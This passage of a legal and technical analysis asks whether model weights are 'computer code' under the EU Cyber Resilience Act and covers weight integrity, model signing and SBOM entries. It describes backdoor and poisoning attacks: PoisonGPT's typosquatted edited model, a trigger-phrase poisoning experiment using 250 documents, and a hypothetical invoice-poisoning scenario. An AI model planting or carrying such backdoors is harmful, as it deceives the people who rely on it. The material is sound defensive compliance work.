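The categories depend on what a file contains, not on who made it or how. The weights that GPT-6 Astra wrote directly for its Breakout network would fall into the same category as weights from an ordinary training run.

The final guidance of 27 July 2026 appears to keep this reading. cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an unofficial guide, reports that the definition of software covers both machine code and source code. The guide describes no rule on AI models. Neither do Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance*, Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), or Orrick's summary, which mentions the EU's AI Act only as an overlap that later guidance may address. The 84-page annex could contain a passing remark about models,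 but the four summaries probably would not all have missed a rule that settled the status of weights.

The Commission also publishes answers to frequently asked questions about the Act and updates them from time to time. *Official FAQs* (2026), by the ORC Working Group, an open-source industry group, lists the seven topics in version 1.2, dated 16 January 2026. The topics range from scope to the transition period, and none of their headings mentions AI models.

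Even an explicit statement from the Commission would not have settled the question, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, the authorities that enforce the Act are likely to start from the Commission's reading, so a company that departs from it should be prepared to explain why.

### The case against counting weights as software

People ordinarily use "code" to mean instructions. On this literal reading, the weights in a safetensors file are not code, because they are only numbers that instructions act on.

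Recital 17 gives this reading some support. It refers to "software and data" that people share openly, which suggests that the legislators distinguished between the two. They could have added data to the definition of software but did not. This is fairly weak evidence because the recital is about the benefits of open sharing, not how to classify AI models.

A better argument rests on legal certainty, the EU law principle that rules imposing burdens must be clear enough for people to know their obligations. Fines under the Act can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to *AI in every product the 24 hour reporting duty included*, an article by the law firm CMS. A company could reasonably conclude that a file of decimals is not "computer code" and that the Act therefore doesn't apply.

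Another problem is that if a file counts as software because a program's behaviour depends on it, a spell-checker's dictionary, a navigation system's map or the table of VAT rates in an accounting program might count too. A publisher that sold only tax tables would then have to carry out a cybersecurity risk assessment and handle vulnerabilities for years. Weights control more of a product's behaviour than a tax table does and are harder to check, but these are differences of degree, and the Act's definition of software sets no threshold.

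The main weakness of the literal reading is that the answer can depend on how someone saved the model. If a programmer wrote the numbers 2 and −3 directly into the line of arithmetic, they would be part of the source code. Pickle files cause a similar problem because they contain operations for rebuilding the weights as well as the numbers. A company could therefore sell the same weights as a pickle file, which is arguably software, and as a safetensors file, which is not.

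A defender of the literal reading can accept that it treats pickle and safetensors files differently. Pickle files can run an attacker's commands and safetensors files can't, so a cybersecurity law could reasonably distinguish them. But the distinction makes no sense for backdoors in the weights, which work equally well in both formats.

### The case for counting them

The argument for including weights starts from the Act's purpose. Its preamble calls for technology-neutral requirements and security throughout the supply chain, and recital 9 notes that attackers can get into a larger system even through less critical products. OSADL (2025), an industry association for open-source software, concludes from the Act's purpose that "product with digital elements" should be interpreted very broadly.

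If the invoice company had built its app fifteen years ago, programmers would have written thousands of lines of code to find totals, dates and bank account numbers. Today a weight file does the same job. The customer relies on it just as much, and an attacker who can change it can send money to the wrong account just as easily. Yet on the literal reading, most of what used to be the company's software no longer counts as software under the Act. That would be an odd result for a technology-neutral law, and it seems to be the best argument for the functional reading.

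The Act's treatment of AI systems gives slight support to counting weights as software. Under the preamble, the risk assessment for AI systems that another EU law classes as high-risk should consider attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples in the training data. Data poisoning works by altering the weights, so the legislators evidently thought about attacks on models. But that passage covers AI systems that are already products with digital elements, and it doesn't turn a weight file into one. The opposing side can also point out that the legislators chose the words "computer code" even though they had AI in mind.

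Paragraph 19 of the Commission's draft, on software that a product needs, may also offer support. A manufacturer might deliver part of a product separately or later, and the Commission's test is whether the software "is necessary for the product to perform its intended functions". For example, a network printer cannot do its job without the drivers that customers download from the manufacturer's website, so the printer and drivers form a single product. The same applies to a fitness wearable and the phone app that displays its measurements.

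This test determines which product a piece of software belongs to, so it can't establish that weights are software. An invoice reader can't read invoices without its model, but applying the test to the model's weights assumes they are already software. The paragraph containing the test also belongs to a section about combining hardware with software. By analogy, the test supports the narrower point that a manufacturer can't take a necessary part out of its product merely by delivering it through a different channel.

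On balance, the literal reading fits the Act's wording better, while the functional reading is closer to its purpose. The Court of Justice considers wording, context and purpose together, so it could adopt either reading. But the functional reading is harder to defend for a plain file of numbers, because its supporters have to explain how something without instructions can consist of code.

### Positions that others have taken

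No regulator, scholar or industry body appears to have published a position on whether weights are computer code under the Act. Writing on AI and the Act is mostly about who is responsible for a model.

CMS comes closest to addressing whether the Act counts weights as software. It regards any business that integrates an AI model into a product and markets it under its own name as a manufacturer, whether the model is open or accessed through a commercial interface. It also calls fine-tuning a "strong indicator" of a substantial modification, a change big enough for the law to treat the result as a new product. This suggests that CMS thinks the Act covers models at least partly, but it is discussing changes to existing products and does not address how the Act classifies a weight file by itself.

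In the talk *How does the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) apply to AI systems?*, Garberding (2026) treats AI systems as products with digital elements. Garberding traces a supply chain from Meta's Llama 3.1 model through a startup that fine-tunes it to a company that sells a digital product, and asks the audience which of the three should have to comply. An AI system includes the program that runs the model, however, so classifying the system as a product with digital elements does not establish that weights are software. The Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA* presents the two laws' timelines side by side and takes no position on weights.

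### Four ways to supply the model

For many companies the dispute has little practical effect. The table shows the likely result for different ways the invoice company could supply its model, assuming it charges for the model. Free releases raise separate questions about open-source software, which a later section covers.

| How the company supplies the model | If weights are not code | If weights are code |
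|---|---|---|
| Inside the installable app | The Act covers the app, weights included | The same, and the weights are a component |
| As a package with executable code | The Act covers the package | The same |
| Through a website or programming interface alone | Outside the Act | Outside the Act |
| Through an app that calls the company's own model service | The Act covers the app and the service | The same |
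| Through an app that calls its fine-tuned weights on an AI provider's service | The Act covers the app, but the remote part is doubtful | The Act probably covers both |
| As a bare weight file | Outside the Act | The Act covers the file |

Customers install the app, with the model weights inside it, and run it on their own computers. It therefore meets the final guidance's requirement for a software product, as Orrick summarises it. Apps always contain things that are not instructions, such as icons, fonts and translated menus, but the manufacturer still has to assess the cybersecurity of the whole product in light of its intended purpose. This app's purpose is to extract payment details, so the assessment has to cover the weights, which determine which details it extracts.

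The company might keep the installer small by having the app download its weights on first launch. The printer example suggests that this makes no difference, since the customer is still buying one product, delivered in two parts. Even if paragraph 19 covered only software, the app that downloads and loads the weights is software, so the company would have to address the risk of the app loading the wrong weights.

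Fine-tuning does not change the company's status. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the final guidance treats anyone who assembles components into a new product and sells it under their own name as the manufacturer of the whole product, even if they bought or adapted the components. The company is therefore responsible for the app whether or not its fine-tuning was a substantial modification of the upstream model.

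The classification of weights may also make no difference to whether two editions of the app count as separate products. Orrick reports that versions of a program are distinct products if they differ in their components, configurations or enabled functions. If the company sells a basic edition with a small model and a professional edition with a larger one, the two are probably separate products whether the weights are a component or part of the configuration. The company can reuse one risk assessment for both if the differences do not affect their cybersecurity, but it would have to check this, because a larger model may respond differently to a malicious invoice.

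Some disagreement remains even for the app. The manufacturer has to exercise due diligence over third-party components, but on the literal reading the upstream weights are not a component, so this duty would not cover them. The company would still have to examine the weights as part of its risk assessment, so it could not ignore where they came from. The section on software bills of materials discusses the effect on component lists, which is harder to avoid.

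Suppose a company sells developers a model that reads invoices, along with Python code for a custom part of the network. Python code is clearly source code, so the package contains software. It makes more sense to treat the package as one software product and assess it as a whole than to argue that the Act covers only the code, which might be 200 lines beside several gigabytes of weights. The buyer is paying for a model that reads invoices, and neither the code nor the weights can do that alone.

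If weights are not code, this leads to an awkward result. When a custom model design becomes popular, the developers of standard inference engines often add support for it, and the model's developer can then stop shipping the Python file. The package would fall outside the Act, even though the weights, their purpose and any backdoor in them had not changed. Most packages already ship without custom code and would also fall outside the Act. Siddiq and colleagues found such code in fewer than 2% of Hugging Face repositories.

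The boundary may be harder to find than that figure implies. Many chat models come with a short template written in Jinja, a templating language with loops and conditions. The inference engine runs the template to put each conversation into the format the model was trained on. Such a template is arguably source code. On a strict literal reading, a few lines of formatting therefore seem to determine whether the Act covers a large language model, which would be a strange result.

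If customers use a model only by uploading invoices to a website or sending them to the company's application programming interface (API), they never receive any software. Orrick and Addleshaw Goddard both report that the final guidance leaves such services outside the Act unless they support a product's functions. How the weights are classified makes no difference. Directive 2022/2555 covers cloud services, but generally only those of medium-sized and larger companies, so a small startup could fall outside both laws.

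The position changes if the company sells an installable app that sends each scan to a model on a server. The model service is then part of the product if it counts as remote data processing. Schutzwerk lists three conditions, all of which have to hold:

- the processing takes place at a distance, which Orrick explains as typically outside the user's or organisation's own environment;
- the product could not perform one of its functions without the processing;
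- the manufacturer designed and developed the software, or someone did so under its responsibility.

The invoice company's own model service would meet all three. This holds even on rented cloud servers, because it matters who developed the software, not who owns the machines. The function doesn't have to be the product's main one. Schutzwerk notes that a manual alternative, such as letting customers type in the details by hand, does not automatically take a function out of consideration.

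If the app instead calls another company's general-purpose model, the third condition is normally not met. The model provider's service is then a dependency rather than part of the invoice company's product, and the invoice company has to assess the risk of relying on it as part of its due diligence. If the company ran an open model on its own service, it would have to make that service meet the Act's requirements. CMS writes that the choice between a commercial API and an open model has little impact on the legal implications, which is right about who the manufacturer is but leaves out this difference in obligations.

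The dispute about weights matters again in an arrangement between these two. Some AI providers let customers fine-tune a model and then host the result on the provider's own inference engine. If weights are software, the invoice company has partly developed the software that does the remote processing, and the third condition probably holds. The provider developed all the software if weights are data, and the company has merely stored a large file with it. Schutzwerk reports that a third party's generic storage service is normally not the manufacturer's software, so the company could argue that the hosted model is also outside its product. This argument would not cover any server code the company wrote itself, which could still count.

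Lawyers and security firms also disagree about which of the systems behind a product the Act covers. Orrick reports that the guidance excludes a manufacturer's internal systems, including the pipelines that build its software and the infrastructure that distributes security updates. Schutzwerk would treat an update service that the manufacturer operates as part of the product. The Act probably doesn't cover the computers on which the invoice company fine-tunes its model, because they resemble a build pipeline. The status of the server that sends new weights to customers is less certain, and the company would be wise to record its reasons for whichever view it takes.

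Suppose a company sells fine-tuned weights as a bare safetensors file, with no app or Python code that would bring the file within the Act, to an accounting-software firm that has its own inference engine. If the weights are code, the file is a software component that the company has placed on the market separately, and the company is its manufacturer. The company would then need a risk assessment, technical documentation, a support period and a CE marking, which is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. If the weights are not code, the Act requires none of these for the file.

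The buyer's duties are much the same whether or not the Act covers the seller. Once the buyer sells an accounting program that contains the weights, it becomes the program's manufacturer and has to deal with the model's risks. But the buyer did not do the fine-tuning and may have no way to investigate a suspicious result. If the Act doesn't cover the seller, the buyer has to rely on its contract, or on any other law that applies, to get information about vulnerabilities and corrected weights.

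Paid add-ons raise the same problem more often. The company could sell its app with a model for German and French invoices and charge extra for a second weight file that handles Greek ones. Orrick reports that modules with separate functions count as standalone products when a manufacturer offers them separately, such as for separate purchase. The Greek file might therefore be its own product under the functional reading. It can't be one under the literal reading, but the app that loads it is still a product, and reading Greek invoices becomes one of the app's foreseeable uses. The company would then have to consider the add-on in the app's risk assessment, so the classification matters less than when it sells the file to a stranger.

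A cautious seller might treat a bare weight file as software in case the Act covers it. The seller can adopt the security measures voluntarily, but using the CE marking is riskier because Regulation 765/2008, the EU's general law on the marking, forbids companies to put it on products that no EU law requires to carry it. Waiting until most of the Act applies in December 2027 also carries some risk, since the duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities is already in force and extends to products already on the market. The seller could avoid most of the doubt by selling the weights with a small program that loads and runs them. The package would then contain code, and the seller would know that it was the manufacturer of a software product.

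## Protecting the integrity of weights

The classification of weights matters much less once they are inside a product. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (Annex I, Part I, point (2)(f)) requires a product to protect the integrity of "data, personal or other, commands, programs and configuration" against changes that the user has not authorised. The invoice app therefore has to protect its weights in any case. They count as programs if they are software, and otherwise as data or perhaps configuration, which is how the introduction to NIST SP 800-218A describes them.

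### What the integrity requirement covers

The requirement applies to anything the product stores, transmits or otherwise processes. It therefore covers weights on the customer's disk, weights the app downloads on first launch, and weights already loaded into memory. The product must also "report on corruptions", although the Act doesn't specify to whom. A sensible reading is that if the app finds an altered weight file, it should stop reading invoices, warn the customer and record the event.

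The Act applies this requirement "where applicable", based on the manufacturer's risk assessment, and a manufacturer that considers it inapplicable must justify this in the technical documentation. That would be hard to do for weights that determine where money goes, given that Agyemang and colleagues changed a model's answers by overwriting 16 bytes. Cost would also be a weak justification, since Orrick reports that the Commission's final guidance measures the remaining risk against a regulatory threshold, not the company's own risk tolerance or budget.

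Guarding the weights on a customer's computer does little against an attacker with full control of the machine, who could replace the whole program, but many attackers have less access. An installer usually puts the program in a folder that only administrators can change. An app that downloads its weights later may store them in the user's own folder, where any program the user runs can overwrite them. Operating systems also often check the publisher's signature on a program, but they don't check a safetensors file that the program reads.

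Customers may still change the model, since the Act only prohibits changes that the user has not authorised. OSADL points out that the Act does not require manufacturers to stop users from modifying the software on a device, though a manufacturer may have to personalise the installation information so that third parties can't use it against the user's wishes. The invoice company could therefore let customers install their own fine-tuned weights, but it should protect this option with a password that each customer chooses, not a code that works on every copy of the app.

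A manufacturer working through Annex I can easily focus on what a model might do and overlook the weights that determine its behaviour. *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes how Clone Systems, a security firm in Cyprus, prepared a monitoring product that contains a locally run language model. The paper links the integrity requirement to the component that collects and stores logs. For the model, it lists threats such as unsafe autonomous actions, drift and manipulative prompts, but not altered weights. It does include the model among the product's supply-chain items, and the pilot did not aim to declare conformity, so the firm may have dealt with tampering elsewhere.

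### Access, confidentiality and updates

Several other points in Annex I support the integrity requirement. Point (2)(d) requires protection from unauthorised access, which for an installed app mostly means file permissions. The engine needs to read the weights, but only the updater needs to write them. Under point (2)(l), the product has to record relevant internal activity, including changes to data, unless the user opts out. The invoice app can log each change to the weight file without logging the contents of the invoices. Point (2)(b) includes the possibility of resetting the product to its original state, so the app needs a way to restore the weights it shipped with.

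How the weights are classified could matter more for confidentiality. Point (2)(e) protects the confidentiality of "data" and, unlike point (2)(f), doesn't mention programs or configuration, so on a strict reading it covers weights only if they are data. The difference is probably small, because the secrets worth protecting in the invoice app are the names and account numbers that the model may have memorised during fine-tuning, rather than the weights themselves, and those details are personal data however the weights are classified. Encrypting the file would not protect them well, since the app has to hold the key to run the model and a determined customer could extract it. This is another reason to remove the personal details before fine-tuning.

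Point (2)(c) requires that a manufacturer can fix vulnerabilities through security updates, and Part II of the annex requires a secure way to distribute them. For the invoice app, some of these updates will contain new weights. An encrypted connection protects a file in transit, but it doesn't help if an attacker takes over the server that sends it. The company should therefore sign each set of weights with a key that it keeps off that server, and the app should check the signature before replacing the old file. The app also needs to reject outdated versions unless the company has authorised a return to one. Otherwise an attacker could send customers correctly signed weights that the company had withdrawn because of a flaw.

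### Due diligence on a downloaded model

Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence so that third-party components, including open-source ones that nobody has placed on the market, don't compromise the security of the product. If weights are not code, this duty doesn't cover the upstream model, but manufacturers still need to do much the same checks for the risk assessment.

Under the European Commission's draft guidance, the manufacturer uses the risk assessment to work out what the product needs from each component. Its due diligence is then to verify that the component meets those needs, using the supplier's documentation and, where appropriate, the manufacturer's own tests. The draft treats third-party components as inputs that the manufacturer can't redesign, but the invoice company has redesigned part of the model by fine-tuning it. It seems most sensible to apply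 due diligence to the model as downloaded and to hold the company fully responsible for whatever its fine-tuning changed. Orrick reports that integrating an open-source component does not make a manufacturer responsible for that component's own compliance with the Act.

The preamble to the Act suggests four ways to check a component, and a manufacturer should use one or more of them depending on the risk. Three are of limited use for an open-weight model:

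- **Checking for a CE marking.** A developer that releases a model free of charge, outside any commercial activity, will normally have no marking to show.
- **Checking the history of security updates.** Developers often publish a new model instead of repairing an old one, so a short history doesn't necessarily mean neglect.
- **Searching public vulnerability databases.** This is worth doing for the inference engine, but finding no entry for a set of weights is weak evidence that they are safe.

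The remaining option is additional security tests, so the company has to put most of its effort for a model into them. Before testing, it can make some checks that take less effort. The preamble doesn't mention these checks, but they fit the purpose of Article 13(5).

| Check | What the company does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Finds the genuine account through the developer's own website | An attacker who has taken over the genuine account |
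| Version | Records the exact revision and always downloads that one | Flaws already in that revision |
| File format | Accepts only data-based formats and reviews any custom code | Backdoors in the numbers |
| Hash | Compares the file with a value published away from the download page | Changes made before the developer computed the hash |
| Known flaws | Searches databases, the developer's notices and published research | Flaws that nobody has reported |

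Attackers can exploit users who don't check a model's publisher carefully. In 2023 the startup Mithril Security demonstrated this with PoisonGPT, an EleutherAI model that it had edited to give a false answer to a particular question. It uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. A hash published on the same page would have matched, since Mithril controlled the page. Google (2023) argued that signatures make such attacks detectable, because the altered model either fails verification or can be traced to whoever signed it. This only works if the user knows whose signature to expect.

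The invoice company has another reason to check the model before fine-tuning it. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites research in which an attacker alters a pre-trained model so that fine-tuning it exposes the private data used in the process. If the company fine-tuned such a model on customers' invoices, it could expose those invoices to every customer who received the finished weights.

### Signing a large model step by step

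A signature lets a user check both that a model is unchanged and who vouches for it. Consider a language model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, or 2 bytes:

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 billion bytes, or 140 GB

Suppose the developer saves the weights as 28 files of 5 GB each, plus four small files for the configuration and tokenizer. Signing and checking the 32 files works as follows.

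1. **The developer hashes each file.** A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 32-byte value. The same file always gives the same value. Changing even one weight gives a different value for all practical purposes, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct a second file with the same hash.
2. **The developer writes a manifest.** This is a list of the files and their hashes, in a fixed format so that the same list always produces the same bytes. The 32 hashes take up 32 × 32 = 1,024 bytes, so about a kilobyte now represents 140 GB.
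3. **The developer signs the manifest.** A private key, which only the developer holds, produces a signature that anyone can check with the matching public key. The signature goes into a separate file, and the weights stay as they are.
4. **The user checks the signature.** The user confirms that it matches the manifest and that it belongs to the developer they expected.
5. **The user hashes the files again.** The program compares each result with the manifest and loads the model only if they all match.

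If an attacker changes one weight in a file, the file's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. If the attacker also updates the manifest, its signature is no longer valid. To pass both checks, the attacker needs the developer's private key or a user who accepts a signature made with someone else's key.

In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project hosted by the standards body OASIS, recommends a single signature over a model's whole manifest. Signing the files separately, it says, makes verification more complicated and can leave their versions mismatched. An attacker could, for example, combine this year's weights with last year's tokenizer, and both files would carry valid signatures even though the developer never released them together.

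Separate hashes for each file also let a computer calculate several at once, and a user who downloads only the safetensors version of a model doesn't need to check the pickle version. For extremely large files, the coalition suggests hashing portions of each file separately. A verifier should also look for files that the manifest doesn't list. An attacker who adds a Python file to the package changes none of the 32 listed hashes, but the engine may run the new file if the user has allowed custom code.

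The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has turned this procedure into a standard format. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard, which works with any model format and with several kinds of key, including a company's existing certificates. It also supports Sigstore, a public service that ties a signature to an online identity, such as a work account, and records it in a public log. With Sigstore, a small developer can sign models without guarding a private key for years. The accompanying tool signs a whole model directory with one command and verifies it with another.

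### When to check, and what it costs

The coalition recommends verifying a model right after download and ideally again just before loading it into memory. Even with the second check, if the program hashes the file and then reads it from disk again, an attacker could swap the file in the short time between the two reads. The program can prevent this by reading the file once and running the copy it hashed.

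The main drawback is time. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. If each parameter takes up 4 bytes, the model is about 6.4 GB, and the slowest hash runs at about 0.25 GB per second. At that speed, hashing the 140 GB model one file at a time would take over nine minutes. Hashing its 28 files in parallel would be much faster, as long as the disk could read them quickly enough.

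Hashing the invoice app's model would take much less time. A model with 800 million parameters at 16 bits takes up 1.6 GB, which the same processor could hash in less than seven seconds. The app could run this check each time it starts, and with a faster hash function most customers would hardly notice the delay. Since cost alone is not a reason to leave a risk untreated, the company would struggle to justify omitting the check.

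Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, moves the hashing to the graphics processor that runs the model, and was up to 269 times faster than their baseline on an ordinary processor. One of its methods is a Merkle tree. Sentry divides the model into blocks, hashes each block, and combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left. With 1 MB blocks, the 140 GB model would have 140,000 blocks and the tree would have 18 levels. If one block changes, Sentry has to redo only that block's hash and 18 combinations.

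Sentry can also produce a hash for each layer of a network, which is useful for fine-tuned models. If the invoice company retrains only the last few layers, it can show that the others still match the upstream developer's release. When it investigates a fault, it knows which layers its own work could have altered directly. If it trains a separate adaptation layer and leaves the original weights alone, it can ship the upstream files with their original signature and sign only its addition. But if fine-tuning changes every layer, the upstream signature no longer applies, and the company has to sign the whole model itself.

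All of this assumes that no one has tampered with the program that checks the weights. An attacker with full control of a customer's computer can alter the app to skip the check. Gan and Ghodsi similarly assume that their users are honest, and suggest that secure hardware could relax this assumption. On an ordinary office computer, the check still detects accidental damage and changes made by a compromised download server or by malware that can write to the weights but not to the program.

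### Adoption so far

The tools are ready to use. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the signing library, developed with OpenSSF, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. HiddenLayer reports that two large model hubs, NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle, are adopting the standard, but it helped write the standard and sells related products, so it is not neutral. A hub can also support signatures while most of its models have none, and there seems to be no public figure for the share of models signed in this format.

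The model the invoice company wants may therefore be unsigned. In that case, the company can hash the files when they arrive, compare the hashes with any the developer has published elsewhere, and sign its own manifest. This signature lets the company detect any later change to the files, but it can't show that the download was genuine.

### Tampering before the signature

A valid signature shows that the files are the ones the signer signed. If someone altered the model before it was signed, the signature covers the altered version. Gan and Ghodsi mention a case at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, in which an intern sabotaged internal models. The coalition therefore recommends signing a model as early as possible. Even a signature made the moment training ends does not protect against malicious training data.

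In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment on how much malicious data an attacker needs to compromise a language model. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random words, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw the phrase. The attack was unreliable with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, which was over 20 times the size of the smallest model's.

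Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The experiment suggests that a roughly fixed number of documents may be enough, and almost anyone can put 250 pages on the internet. But producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than quietly replacing one bank account number with another, and the researchers did not show that the backdoor would survive the further training that models usually get before release. In a draft specification for signing models, Sharif describes the result as holding for all model and dataset sizes, which goes beyond what the researchers tested.

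The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, which matters more to the invoice company. Suppose the company collects 50,000 invoices, and someone has slipped in a few hundred with a particular logo and a wrong account number. These would be less than 1% of the collection, and overall accuracy might hardly change. The company would then sign the model, every hash would match, and each customer's app would verify the weights as authentic.

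Integrity checks on the data can block some of these attacks. Gan and Ghodsi describe research by Carlini and colleagues on datasets that are lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy an expired domain from such a list and change what later users download from it. If the dataset's compilers had recorded a hash of each item, users could detect the substitution. But a hash can't reveal a document that was already malicious when the compilers collected it.

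Some guidance blurs this distinction. RAND, an American research organisation, lists regular verification and validation of weights as a control against poisoned training data. That is right if validation includes testing how the model behaves, but comparing hashes would not detect the poisoning. The coalition is clearer that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance or robustness. But it also claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". That is not a safe assumption in the EU where, according to the Act's preamble, manufacturers can be liable for damage from unsafe products regardless of fault.

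Signed records of how a model was made can help more. The coalition proposes provenance claims, in which a named party states which process and inputs produced a model. If someone later finds that a dataset was poisoned, companies can search these records for every model trained on it, which could shorten an investigation from months to an afternoon. The records' accuracy depends on the signer's honesty, and they don't show that the data was clean.

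### Which duties reach back before the signature

Some duties under the Cyber Resilience Act begin well before a manufacturer signs the finished weights, although the Act does not require anyone to certify that training data is clean. Article 13 covers how a manufacturer designs, develops and produces a product, and the risk assessment has to inform each of those stages. Fine-tuning is part of developing the invoice app, so the company has to consider who could add documents to its invoice collection, who could change the training program, and how it would notice. Signing the finished weights would not make up for letting anyone in the office edit the training invoices. The technical documentation must also describe the production and monitoring processes and how the company validated them.

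The Act mentions data poisoning by name only for high-risk AI systems, and an invoice reader is unlikely to be one. Manufacturers of other products must still assess cybersecurity risks, and that duty is not limited to a list of threats. After the 2025 experiment, a manufacturer could hardly argue that poisoned training data was unforeseeable.

Annex I also forbids a manufacturer to release a product with *known* exploitable vulnerabilities. An undiscovered backdoor doesn't breach this rule, although the company might still have breached its other duties if it barely tested the model. Testing has to continue after release. According to Orrick, manufacturers are expected under the final guidance to review whether new threats call for new tests, not just repeat the old ones at intervals. If researchers publish a trigger that works on the upstream model, the invoice company should try it on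 its own version.

The Act applies much less directly to the upstream developer's training. The invoice company must do due diligence on the model, but it can't inspect data that the developer never published. The developer has that data, but it probably has none of a manufacturer's duties if it released the model free of charge and doesn't make money from it. The invoice company is therefore left mainly with testing the model's behaviour and choosing a developer that discloses more about its data.

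If the invoice company discovers that an attacker has interfered with its own fine-tuning, it may have to report this even if no customer has lost money. The preamble describes the severe incidents that a manufacturer must report as ones that affect its development, production or maintenance processes and could increase the risk to users. It gives the example of malicious code in the channel for security updates, but altered weights would also fit the description, whether or not they count as code. Poisoning at the upstream developer does not affect the company's own processes, so the company would instead have to treat the result as a possible vulnerability in its product.

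## Listing models in a software bill of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a product and records each one's version, producer and dependencies. Companies mostly need it when something goes wrong. If researchers publish a flaw in an image-decoding library, a company with SBOMs for its 40 products can search them and find out within minutes which products contain the affected version. Without SBOMs, it has to ask its developers, some of whom may have left. The same search could work for a flaw in an open-weight model, but only if the SBOM lists the model and identifies it the same way the announcement does.

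### What the Act requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (Annex I, Part II, point (1)) requires manufacturers to identify and document the vulnerabilities and components in their products. This includes drawing up an SBOM in a commonly used, machine-readable format that covers "at the very least the top-level dependencies". The Act doesn't define "top-level dependencies", but the term normally means the components that a product uses directly. The invoice app calls its inference engine directly, so the SBOM must include the engine. The company may leave out a mathematics library that only the engine calls.

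The SBOM is part of the technical documentation. Manufacturers don't have to publish it, but a market surveillance authority can request it if necessary to check compliance. The invoice company can therefore record which open-weight model it started from without telling its competitors.

At a June meeting, the European Commission told its expert group that, for the purposes of the Act, SBOMs are used only for vulnerability handling, according to the minutes of the *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026). On that view, a manufacturer can omit details about a model that don't help anyone find or fix a flaw, such as its response time. The statement does not fit well with Article 13(25), which lets authorities collect SBOMs to assess how far the EU depends on particular software components, especially open-source ones. If manufacturers leave models out, authorities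 could miss a heavy reliance on two or three open-weight models.

The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by adopting an implementing act under Article 13(24) to specify the format and elements of an SBOM. Members of the expert group asked about this in June, but the minutes record no commitment to adopt one.

### Whether a model is a top-level dependency

The Act defines an SBOM as a record of "components included in the software elements" of a product, and a component has to be software or hardware. The dispute about whether weights are computer code therefore matters even for weights inside an app. If they are code, the fine-tuned model is clearly a top-level dependency, since the app loads it directly and can't read invoices without it. Otherwise, the SBOM has to cover the engine and any Python code in the model package, but not the weights.

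The company should probably list the weights whether or not the Act treats them as software. It has to document the vulnerabilities in its product as well as the components, and it would struggle to document a backdoor in a file that its records don't identify. The Act doesn't forbid extra entries, and adding one takes little work. If the company leaves the model out, an authority that considers weights to be software could find the SBOM incomplete.

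The base model, meaning the open-weight model before fine-tuning, is harder to classify. If fine-tuning changed every layer, the company doesn't ship the original weights and the app never loads them, so the base model may not be a dependency, even if weights are software. An SBOM that only just met the legal minimum might then list "invoice-model 3.2", a name nobody outside the company would recognise, without identifying the base model. That omission matters because outside researchers are much more likely to study the base model than one company's invoice reader. If the company instead trained a separate adaptation layer and ships it with the original weights, the app needs both files to run, so the base model is a dependency in the ordinary sense.

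### How CycloneDX and SPDX classify models

Most SBOMs use one of two open formats, CycloneDX or SPDX. In a survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 44% of respondents reported using CycloneDX and 29% SPDX (*SBOM Adoption State of Play*, 2026). Both formats can describe models, and neither classifies them as ordinary software libraries.

CycloneDX gives every component a type, such as "application", "library" or "firmware". It has separate types for machine-learning models and data, although its description of data as a collection of discrete values that convey information would also fit a weight file quite well. *Minimum Elements*, a proposal for checking AI entries with the open-source tool sbomqs, uses the model type for models and the data type for training datasets. A model entry can also include a model card, a structured description of the model's architecture, training and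 limitations.

SPDX 3 divides its vocabulary into profiles, including one for AI and one for datasets. The AI profile adds fields for details such as the model's type, how its developer trained it, and whether it used sensitive personal information. An SPDX document can link a model to a dataset through a "trained on" relationship.

SPDX defines an AI package as a kind of software package. This does little to support treating weights as software, because SPDX defines a dataset package the same way, and few people would call a folder of scanned invoices software. Both formats are meant to record useful facts about components, so their categories are weak evidence of what "computer code" means in the Act.

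A company may not need to change its tools much to list a model. ENISA cites a technical guideline from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security that calls for CycloneDX 1.6 or later, or SPDX 3.0.1 or later, and these versions already support models.

### An entry for the invoice app

The table shows what the invoice company might record about its model and engine. The names are invented and the hashes shortened.

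| Field | Fine-tuned model | Base model | Inference engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycloneDX type | machine-learning-model | machine-learning-model | library |
| Name and version | invoice-model 3.2 | reader-base, revision 7c1e… | run-engine 1.8.4 |
| Producer | The invoice company | The upstream developer | The engine's maintainers |
| Identifier | The company's own serial number | `pkg:huggingface/upstream/reader-base@7c1e…` | `pkg:pypi/run-engine@1.8.4` |
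| SHA-256 hash | 4be0… (file as shipped) | a93d… (file as downloaded) | 58f1… (file as shipped) |
| Licence | The company's commercial licence | Apache 2.0 | MIT |
| Relationship | The app depends on it | The fine-tuned model descends from it | The app depends on it |

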